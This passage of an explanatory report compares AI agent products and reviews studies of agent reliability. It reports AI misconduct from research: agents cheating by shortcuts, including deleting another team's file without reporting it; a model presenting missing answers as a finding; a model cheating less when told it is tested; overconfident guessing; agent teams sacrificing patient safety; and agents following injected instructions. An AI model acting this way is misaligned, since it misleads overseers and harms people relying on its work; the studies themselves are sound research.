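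Even a required approval works poorly with a market order, because the price keeps moving while the Teammate waits. Suppose a Teammate proposes to buy 200 shares at $50 and the owner approves 20 minutes later, when the price is $51.50. The purchase costs $300 more than the owner probably expected. A limit order at $50.20 or an approval that expires after a minute or two would prevent this. Skipping approval would also avoid the delay, but then nobody would check the trade before it happens.

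A Teammate that reads news and forums to decide when to sell could also lose money if it follows a hidden instruction or treats a false press release as genuine, much as Comet did with the phishing email. People who spread false rumors to move share prices already try to fool automated trading programs. The Teammate could also run out of credits and stop watching an order just as the price falls.

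The owner would most likely bear the loss from a bad trade. Brokers generally treat an order that arrives through a customer's login as the customer's order, whether a person or a program placed it. Refunded credits would not make up for the loss, and the launch coverage contains no promise to cover trading losses. An owner could try to sue Perplexity, for instance if a fault in its software placed the same order twice. The August ruling would not settle such a claim, since the court expressly left open whether Perplexity can be liable for an agent's actions in other contexts.

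Anyone who wants to try this would do better to start by giving the Teammate read-only access to the brokerage account and placing the orders themselves. If they later let it trade, they could open a separate account with a small balance and no borrowing, which would roughly limit the loss from a mistake to that balance.

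## Evidence on leaving agents in charge of ongoing work

Press coverage of Teammates through early December consists mostly of launch reports, with no independent tests or detailed user accounts, although some may exist elsewhere. One reason is probably that ongoing work takes longer to evaluate. Reviewers could judge Perplexity Computer within days by looking at the report or website it had made, but they can learn much less about ongoing work in that time. The journalists' trials of Dots had the same limit.

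The best evidence therefore comes from studies of similar agents and from tests of the models that Teammates use, including the default, Claude Opus 5.5. Perplexity's memory system, sub-agents and shared projects could make a Teammate do better or worse than those results suggest.

### What people delegate to agents

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents: Early Evidence from Perplexity* found that people used Comet's agent mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations. It also found more use in countries with a higher GDP per person, according to *How are AI agents used?*. The study used Perplexity's own usage data, and Perplexity employees helped write it. The findings are plausible, but outsiders can't check the data, which cover what people asked the agent to do but not how well it did it.

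OpenAI has similar data on its coding agent, Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) used automated classifiers to sort Codex tasks, so the researchers did not have to read anyone's messages. It compared individual users, organizations and OpenAI's own workers. Those workers have unlimited use of AI, know the models well and share tips, so the paper treats their habits as a possible preview of the future rather than as typical of companies today.

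Perplexity's engineers, who had used an internal "Teammate" since May, were presumably in much the same position. They could ask the people who built it for help when something went wrong. A Max subscriber on limited credits has to be more selective, so enthusiasm inside the company is weak evidence that Teammates will be worthwhile for customers.

### Doing a whole job unaided

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could complete 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, all of which clients had paid professionals to do. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects.

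Scores rose quickly over the next year. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives about 21% for Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. That would be about 50 and 99 projects out of 240, respectively.

A Teammate on its default model would therefore probably fail to match a professional on most projects like these. The index is a strict test, though, because the client wanted finished work. A Teammate's owner may be happy with a good draft and can answer questions along the way. But freelance projects also have a brief and an end, so the index does not measure whether an agent would still notice a problem six weeks after delivery.

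Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, wrote that Claude Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommended Fable 5.2 for tasks that are difficult, very complex or long. A Teammate that sorts bug reports probably doesn't need it. An owner who wants a full market analysis might do well to switch to it, if Perplexity offers it for Teammates and the owner can afford the extra credits.

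#### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, from October. Epoch gave six models tasks that it does regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it uses for employees. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%.

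A score of 65% doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results if an employee had submitted it. A person still had to find and fix the mistakes. The models may also have earned their points on the easier parts of each task. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment or learning a style from examples. Given many samples of Epoch's graphics, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer's was clean and simple.

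In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the tested models too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A Teammate could make the same kind of mistake if its connection to a bug tracker failed and it reported that there were no new bugs that week.

A commenter on the post saw a similar pattern in the first results of the Remote Labor Index. Of the failures there, 45.6% were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. An owner will usually notice a malformed file right away, but noticing substandard research requires knowing the subject.

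Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. However, two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would, and Epoch had already begun to automate part of its chart-making after the October round.

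Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that the model matches or exceeds Fable 5.1 on many evaluations, so the October score of 65% is a reasonable rough guide to the default Teammate. Epoch's tasks also resemble a Teammate's work more closely than most benchmarks do, because the models had to gather context and use tools. The results suggest that owners will get useful work that needs editing. That may be fine for a weekly competitor report, but when a Teammate answers customers directly, nobody edits its replies before customers see them.

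### Guessing and cheating

Owners also need to know whether a Teammate will admit that it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 at maximum effort guessed, rather than declining to answer, on 50% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The rate was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

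The 50% figure is the share of wrong guesses among the questions the model doesn't answer correctly. If it got 70 of 100 questions right, it would guess wrongly on 15 and decline the other 15. A Teammate can look things up, which should reduce the number of questions it can't answer. The tendency to guess matters most when a search fails, for instance because a store has blocked the Teammate.

Agents can also cheat by taking a shortcut that appears to meet their goal. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in early December, measures how often 20 models do this on ordinary tasks, averaging each model's rate over 25 scenarios. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini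 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%.

The scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A Teammate could easily get a similar assignment, and its owner would see only that there was now plenty of space.

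A rate of 4.1% is low for the field, but it depends heavily on the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a different set of scenarios with tempting shortcuts, in which Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10%. The work took only a couple of days, so peralice calls it very tentative.

peralice also found that Fable 5.2 behaved differently when it knew about the test. In one scenario, it took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment measured agents' behavior. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. If a model can recognize a test without such a line, it may cheat more in real work than its published score suggests. peralice did not show this for Opus 5.5.

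The goals an owner sets probably matter as much as the model's average rate. A Teammate told to reduce the number of open bug reports can do so by closing them without fixing the bugs. A goal of getting each customer who reported a bug to confirm the fix would be harder to cheat on. Neither set of scenarios measured prompt injection. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 resisted it about as well as Opus 5 or better.

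### Repeating a job for a month

A small failure rate matters more in ongoing work because the agent has many chances to fail. If each run succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* runs succeed is *pⁿ*. A Teammate that runs once a day with a 99% success rate would have a 74% chance of getting through 30 days without a failure. With a 95% success rate, the chance would be 21%.

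A month without failures is much harder to achieve when a Teammate runs more often. One that runs every hour for 30 days and succeeds 99% of the time will fail about seven times, and has less than a one in 1,000 chance of a perfect month. At 99.9% per run, that chance is still only 49%. A daily Teammate needs to succeed on about 99.65% of its runs to have a 90% chance of a perfect month. None of the tests above measures reliability nearly that precisely.

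Some jobs can tolerate an occasional failure during the month. If a Teammate reports a price change a day late, for example, the owner has probably lost little. The calculation applies more directly to jobs in which one failure does lasting damage, such as paying suppliers or placing trades.

#### What human review changes

An owner who reads each result can stop some mistakes before they do harm. The next table shows the chance that no mistake gets through in 30 days, assuming the runs are independent and the owner catches a fixed share of the mistakes.

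| Success rate per run | No review | Owner catches half | Owner catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 86% | 97% |
| 95% | 21% | 47% | 86% |

An agent that is 95% reliable is thus about as safe with a careful reviewer as a 99% reliable agent is with a careless reviewer. Reviewing a Teammate for ten minutes a day takes five hours of the owner's time each month.

Few owners are likely to keep catching 90% after weeks of good reports, and new users may be lenient from the start. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of people trying two agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator, participants were charitable even when the agents failed at their tasks. Most praised the detail of the results, and one said, "This is worth it in every sense of the word." None had used an agent before, so novelty may explain some of their leniency. But Teammates also produce long, detailed reports, and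 the length of a report doesn't show that it is correct.

Review also does nothing about warnings that the Teammate should have sent and didn't.

#### When errors are not independent

In practice, failures often have a common cause. Suppose 100 owners each have a Teammate that writes a daily report, and 30 of the 3,000 reports in a month (1%) are bad. If the failures are independent, about 26 owners will get at least one bad report, and most of those will get only one. But if a single Teammate misunderstood its brief on the first day, all 30 bad reports could go to its owner and none to the other 99.

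If errors cluster, the chance of a perfect month is therefore higher than the 74% figure suggests, but the worst months can also be worse. One correction on the first day prevents 29 more bad reports, but an owner who misses the misunderstanding then will probably miss it again, because every later report looks like the one already accepted. By then the mistake may also be in the Teammate's memory. Owners should do most of their checking on the first few runs, and occasionally compare a later report with the original sources instead of the previous report.

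The agent that does the work and the agent that checks it can also make errors for the same reason. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5% of runs and a second agent catches 90% of those mistakes. If nothing else goes wrong, 30 runs will all be correct 86% of the time. If the second agent uses the same model, has the same blind spots and catches only 40% of the mistakes, all 30 runs will be correct just 40% of the time. These catch rates are invented, but there is some evidence for the problem. In Epoch's November test, models preferred their own output to better work by humans, which would make them less reliable as reviewers.

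*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how similarly copies of a model can act. In the experiment, groups of nine agents saw the same information and chose where to send their requests. A group could complete at most eight jobs, and it did best when its agents did not all make the same choice. The researchers gave the agents in each group either one shared number or a different number each.

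With OpenAI's Sol model, groups completed an average of 5.12 jobs when every agent had the same number and 7.25 when the numbers differed. With Google's Gemini, the average rose from 5.50 to 7.25. Overall, agents chose the most popular option about equally often in both conditions, but the choices were better spread within each group when the numbers differed. Anthropic's Haiku was unaffected because its agents chose the same option every time. An owner who asks three identical sub-agents for a second opinion may likewise get the same opinion from all three. Giving them different sources to read should help more than adding a fourth sub-agent.

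### Agents working as a team

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that teams of agents often handled safety worse than a single agent using the same model. In principle, though, Teammates in a shared project, or the sub-agents of a single Teammate, could catch one another's mistakes.

In their main experiment, a manager agent divided a programming job among eight coder agents. The team had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. No program could meet both goals, because catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test group, which would bring the average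 cost to $1,445 even if everyone else was sent home. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The difference was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. In a second experiment, agents built a news recommender and had to choose between limiting misinformation and getting more views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents in that experiment, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. An owner can't predict how a team will behave from how well the model does alone, or even from how its teams do on another job.

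#### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. The coders concentrated on their own modules. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem once they discovered it. Together, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the safety gap in the sepsis experiment. They explained the recommender results less well.

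The researchers tried several remedies. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models in the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. The best results came when the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the sepsis experiment, the share of cases caught was on average 32 percentage points higher with this combination than with the ordinary team. The combination also closed most of the gap in the recommender experiment, except with Opus 4.6.

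The ordinary team in this study looks a lot like a single Teammate with sub-agents. In both, one agent divides the work among others, which each complete a part without messaging one another. The study's manager could read the shared files but not edit them, whereas a Teammate collects and checks the results itself. A Teammate that tests the complete product might avoid some of these failures, but one that only checks that each part matches its assignment could miss the same problems as the manager.

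Teammates that share a project are closer to the version with a group chat, because they can message each other and use the same files. Each also has its own role, which gives it a reason to ignore problems outside that role. A Teammate in charge of advertising might notice that the shop's website promises impossible delivery times but leave the problem to the customer-service Teammate. The study suggests that the owner should make one Teammate responsible for the whole result and write the limits that apply to everyone into the project's instructions. Nobody has tested this with Teammates, and the study did not include Opus 5.5.

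#### Agents that serve different people

The agents in that study had a common goal. In a company, different employees' agents may have different goals for the same budget or calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each agent served a different person. The comparison covered five models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. The teams did worse overall in every setting.

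The largest gap appeared where four to 16 researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs overnight. The budget was too small for all the jobs, so someone had to decide which mattered most. With Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, a coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for a team whose agents could message one another and 7% for a team whose agents could not. As teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%.

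In a simulated clinic, urgent patients needed appointments in a calendar that was already full. Teams of agents did worst when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In those cases, Opus 5 teams booked the urgent patient in time and found the displaced patient a new slot 70% of the time, compared with 85% for a coordinator. In 80% of the cases that the Opus 5 teams missed, at least one agent eventually had all the facts about the patient's urgency but no agent made the booking, so missing information was not the main reason for the failures.

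In a third setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip in which one person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Someone almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent read it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the researchers reran episodes that Opus 5 teams had failed, the teams satisfied the request in 45.5% of them without any changes. That rose to 73.1% when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

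The results apply only partly to Teammates, because those in one project usually serve one owner. The results apply more directly when colleagues make requests in Slack or when several employees' Teammates use the same company systems. The message delivery problem could affect even a single owner, because Perplexity has not said whether a Teammate must read its messages before it acts.

All of an owner's Teammates use the same monthly credits, so one long market report could leave too few for the others. The study's fourth setting closely resembles this situation. Four agents had to get software fixes approved before a deadline, and there was not enough time for all of them. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value by themselves and 97% with a lead and a stated order of priority. They did about as well with the order alone. An owner with several Teammates can easily set such an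 order by stating in the project's instructions whose work comes first when credits run low.

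## How Teammates, Dots and Duet differ

None of those studies tested Teammates, Dots or Duet, so this comparison starts from what the companies have published. The table describes the products as of early December 2026. "Not published" means the information is in neither the companies' material nor the press coverage.

| | Teammates | Dots | Duet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended user | People with ongoing projects, such as engineers, marketers and researchers | Individuals, at work and at home | Professionals and small-business owners |
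| Model, and whether the user can change it | Claude Opus 5.5 by default; the user can choose others | GPT-6 Astra at launch; choice of model not published | Claude Opus 5.5; choice of model not published |
| Own computer | Yes, in the cloud; the user can take control | Yes, in the cloud; the user can watch | Not published; the user cannot watch its browser |
| How often it checks for changes | Described as always on; runs on automations; interval not published | Described as always on; interval not published | Every few hours |
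| Agents per user | Several; maximum not published | One at launch, with several promised "soon"; current number not published | One running thread; maximum not published |
| Ways to reach it | Web, iPhone, Mac, Slack | ChatGPT, voice call, Slack, Microsoft Teams, CarPlay; texts for eligible US Pro users | iPhone and Android apps, claude.ai; text or voice |
| Actions that need approval | Those in the owner's rules; fixed list not published | Sensitive actions, website logins, every purchase | Big steps, such as payments and deletions |
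| Plans and countries | Max only; countries not published | Plus, Pro and Business worldwide; on by default in Enterprise | Claude Pro and Max in the United States, by waitlist |
| Price | $200 a month, plus any extra credits | From $20 a month | No charge beyond the subscription |

Most of the facts on Teammates come from Sugue and Kanchwala. The facts on Dots come mainly from OpenAI's December announcement and release notes, and the Plus price comes from OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*

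The approval row matters most when an owner forgets to set a rule. OpenAI and Anthropic have each named kinds of action that their agents ask for approval before taking, even if the user never mentioned them. Perplexity's published material leaves the owner to set rules for when a Teammate must ask. A Teammate whose owner forgot to mention refunds might issue one without asking, unless Computer's "Always ask" setting also covers Teammates.

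Dots are also the only product of the three that a company can readily give its staff, because Teammates and Duet come by default only with individual plans. OpenAI wants Enterprise customers to use their free trial to work out which controls their teams need, according to the announcement quoted in らぼまる's *Dots、ChatGPT Plusで世界中で利用可能に EEA・UK・スイスにも* (2026).

### What "always on" means

An "always on" agent is probably one that can start at any moment. It almost certainly doesn't run its model all the time, because that would cost a great deal even on a quiet day. According to OpenAI's September release notes, an automation in ChatGPT can start when a supported plugin reports a change in a connected app. Dots presumably use the same method where a plugin supports it. For other apps, the software has to check for changes at intervals, as Duet does.

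Duet may therefore differ less from the others than the labels suggest, and how much depends on the app. If Duet checked every three hours, an email that arrived at a random time would wait 90 minutes on average and three hours at most. That delay would hardly matter for a morning brief, but it would make Duet unsuitable as an on-call engineer. An owner who sets a Teammate to run every three hours to save credits gets the same delay.

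### Several roles or one person's day

Each Teammate's thread holds one job, while Duet's single thread holds everything its user has asked for. Anthropic designed Duet to decide "what needs you, what can wait", which it can do only if it sees the whole day. If a customer threatens to leave on the morning a permit expires, Duet can compare the two problems and put one first. Separate Teammates for customers and permits would each send an alert, and the owner would have to rank the alerts.

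Separate roles have advantages too. A thread about one job grows more slowly, so the software has to summarize it less often. A correction meant for one role is also less likely to affect another. If the owner tells a Teammate to keep its Slack updates to one line, a different Teammate that writes to customers shouldn't shorten its messages. This second benefit would shrink if all of an owner's Teammates share one memory, and Perplexity has not made clear whether they do.

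Dots are closer to Duet in this respect, but they cover more parts of a user's life. In December, OpenAI suggested that a dot could rearrange the shifts at a volunteer event, or build a website for someone's side business and then keep looking for leads. Anthropic gives personal errands less priority in Duet. OpenAI's specialist dots for companies come closest to Teammates, but they were still in small pilots when OpenAI announced them.

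### One shared inbox in three products

In this imaginary example, an online shop that sells coffee machines receives 20 complaints a day at an address the owner shares with two employees. The owner wants a draft reply to each complaint and a warning about any serious one. The label "(inferred)" marks steps that the companies have not described.

To set up a Teammate, the owner gives it the role of complaints handler and connects the inbox through the Gmail plugin. The owner can use Perplexity's sample customer support brief almost unchanged, including its rule to check before any refund. With a dot, the owner sets the goal, connects the inbox and writes Custom Rules. With Duet, the owner would explain the job in the running thread, and Duet would keep the instructions in Claude's memory or in a skill (inferred).

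At 10 a.m. on Tuesday, a customer emails to demand a refund because a new machine has leaked. The email starts the Teammate within minutes (inferred), and the dot may react as fast (inferred). If Duet last checked at 9:55, it might not find the email until early afternoon.

Each agent then looks up the order and drafts a reply. If the shop's order system has no plugin, the Teammate and the dot can open it in their own browsers. Duet can probably do so too (inferred), but the owner can't watch it work. Duet should be able to handle complaints in batches, because it drafts refunds for 27 failed deliveries overnight in Anthropic's café example.

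The Teammate asks about the refund because the brief requires it. The dot asks because a refund is a sensitive action (inferred), and its reply goes through auto-review first because the reply shares information with an outsider. Duet asks before making a payment and, in Anthropic's example, before emailing an investor, so it would probably also ask before writing to an angry customer (inferred).

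Duet has one more check suited to an inbox that strangers can write to. Anthropic says its new classifier and instructions are designed to reject requests for "the strictest tier of information". A password is presumably in that tier, but customers' home addresses may not be, so a hidden request for addresses might get past this check.

The two employees can talk to the Teammate or the dot in Slack, so either agent could tell one employee that the other employee has already answered a customer (inferred). Anthropic has not described a way for colleagues to use the owner's Duet. If each employee had a separate Duet, two Duets might draft different replies to the same complaint (inferred), much as agents serving different people interfered with one another in the *Worse Together* experiments.

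By Thursday, six more customers have reported leaks, and all seven machines came from one batch. The Teammate has the best chance of spotting this, because its thread contains little except complaints (inferred). It could then message another Teammate that handles purchasing. The advantage of a dot or Duet is that it can also read the owner's calendar. If the owner is meeting the manufacturer on Friday, it could add the leaks to the meeting notes (inferred). The complaints Teammate would do this only if its role or project led it to look at the calendar.

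#### What the inbox would cost

If every complaint starts the Teammate, it runs 600 times in 30 days, and the plan's 10,000 credits allow almost 17 per reply. The lower of Perplexity's two ranges, for a light task in Computer, is 15 to 70 credits. At 70 credits per reply, the month would take 42,000 credits. The extra 32,000 would cost $320, which is over the default $200 limit on purchases, so the Teammate would stop before the month ended.

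The owner could have the Teammate answer the complaints in batches three times a day. That makes 90 runs a month, with 111 credits for each. Each run would have to handle six or seven emails but would load the brief and the shop's policies only once. Customers would wait about as long as they would with Duet.

A similar calculation isn't possible for dots or Duet, because OpenAI has temporarily raised the usage limits for dots, and Duet shares its limits with the user's other work in Claude. A busy inbox could leave a Duet user with little Claude usage for other work, but it wouldn't lead to an unexpected bill.

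In principle, a Teammate fits this job best, because complaint handling is an ongoing role with clear rules. But this shop would have to run it on the owner's personal Max subscription, and a dot on a Business plan looks more practical for three people. Duet makes more sense for an owner who answers every complaint alone and wants to hear about them alongside everything else.

### Comparisons so far

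The press coverage through early December contains no test in which all three products did the same job. In *Claude Duet vs. ChatGPT Dots*, published by Engadget on December 8, Bonifacic (2026) compared the two personal assistants and concluded that one is cuter but both are capable in their own ways, without naming an overall winner.

Kanchwala compared all three products in launch week, using what the companies and other outlets had said about them. The comparison shows which features each company offers, but not how well they work. Sacra's comparison of Perplexity Computer with Anthropic's Claude Cowork is useful background, but it doesn't cover Teammates.

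A proper test is difficult partly because the tester would need Perplexity Max and ChatGPT Plus, which together cost $220 a month, as well as a Claude subscription in the United States and an invitation to Duet.

Teammates and Duet both use Claude Opus 5.5, so if one answered the coffee-machine complaints much better, the likely reason would be the software around the model. If a dot did better, the reason would be harder to identify, because both the model and the software differ. The tester could partly separate the two effects by also running a Teammate on GPT-6 Astra, if Perplexity offers that model for Teammates.

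On existing evidence, the default models don't seem far apart in general ability. GPT-6 Astra scored the same in Epoch AI's October test as Claude Fable 5.1, which is a rough guide to Opus 5.5. For most owners, how the product finds work, asks questions and remembers corrections may well matter more than the model.

### Running on a competitor's model

Teammates, unlike Duet and dots, run by default on a model from a company that sells a rival agent, Anthropic. Perplexity therefore pays a competitor for an essential part of the product. The two companies also compete in coding. In July, The Next Web reported that Perplexity's internal "Teammate" tool could compete with Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code, both AI coding products.

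#### The case for choice

Perplexity's best argument is that no model is best at everything. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than most models in Gray Swan's test of cheating, but it guessed far more often than Google's Gemini 4 Argon in Artificial Analysis's test. If Perplexity offers a model like Argon for Teammates, the shop's owner could use it to look up warranty terms, where a wrong guess would be expensive, and use Claude for the letters. Anthropic hasn't announced such an option for Duet. OpenAI lets users pick among its own models in ChatGPT Work and Codex, but it names only GPT-6 Astra in its launch note for dots.

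Being able to choose the model also protects a Teammate's owner from a supplier's mistakes. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it deceived users, and had an older model to fall back on. If a new version of Claude had a similar fault, a Teammate's owner could switch to another company's model without rebuilding the role, plugins and project, while a Duet user would have to wait for Anthropic to respond.

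But changing the model in a Teammate that has worked for months has its own risks. The new model may interpret "flag anything important" differently, and it will read summaries that another model wrote. The owner would have to check its first few results as closely as those of a new Teammate. Most owners will probably never open the setting, so they will benefit from the choice of models only if Perplexity picks a good default.

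#### The case against dependence

Perplexity's weakness is clearest in the price. It presumably pays Anthropic whenever a Teammate uses Claude, while Anthropic pays only its own running costs for Duet. To use invented figures, if a month of work cost Anthropic $10 to run and it charged other companies $20, Anthropic would need $10 per user to cover that work and Perplexity would need $20, before any other costs. This may partly explain why Perplexity meters Teammates in credits on a $200 plan while its rivals include their agents in ordinary subscriptions. The rivals may also be accepting losses to win users.

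Anthropic and OpenAI can also develop the model and the agent together. Anthropic says it designed Duet around Opus 5.5. If an agent tends to misjudge urgency, Anthropic can change the model's training as well as the app, while Perplexity can only change its instructions and software or switch models. A model supplier could also give its own agent a new model first, or raise the price for other companies.

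A complete cutoff seems less likely. Anthropic earns money when a Teammate uses Claude, and it would lose that income to OpenAI or Google if it refused to sell. Perplexity can also switch models, as it did when it changed Computer's main model from Claude to GPT-5.5 between February and May. But OpenAI now sells a competing agent too, so that switch still left Perplexity relying on a competitor. Open models, such as the version of Qwen in Portable Computer, would free Perplexity from both companies, but Perplexity's software sends the hardest tasks from that model to a larger one in the cloud.

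Customers share this dependence. A complaint that a Teammate handles on its default settings presumably passes through both Perplexity's systems and systems that run Anthropic's model, so the shop has to trust two companies with its customers' details, whereas with Duet it would have to trust only one of them.

Offering a choice of models probably helps Perplexity stay in business more than it improves the typical Teammate. It gives Perplexity some bargaining power and lets it switch if one model falls behind. But it gives subscribers little reason to pay ten times the price of ChatGPT Plus, unless they switch models often or Perplexity's software does the job noticeably better with the same Claude model.
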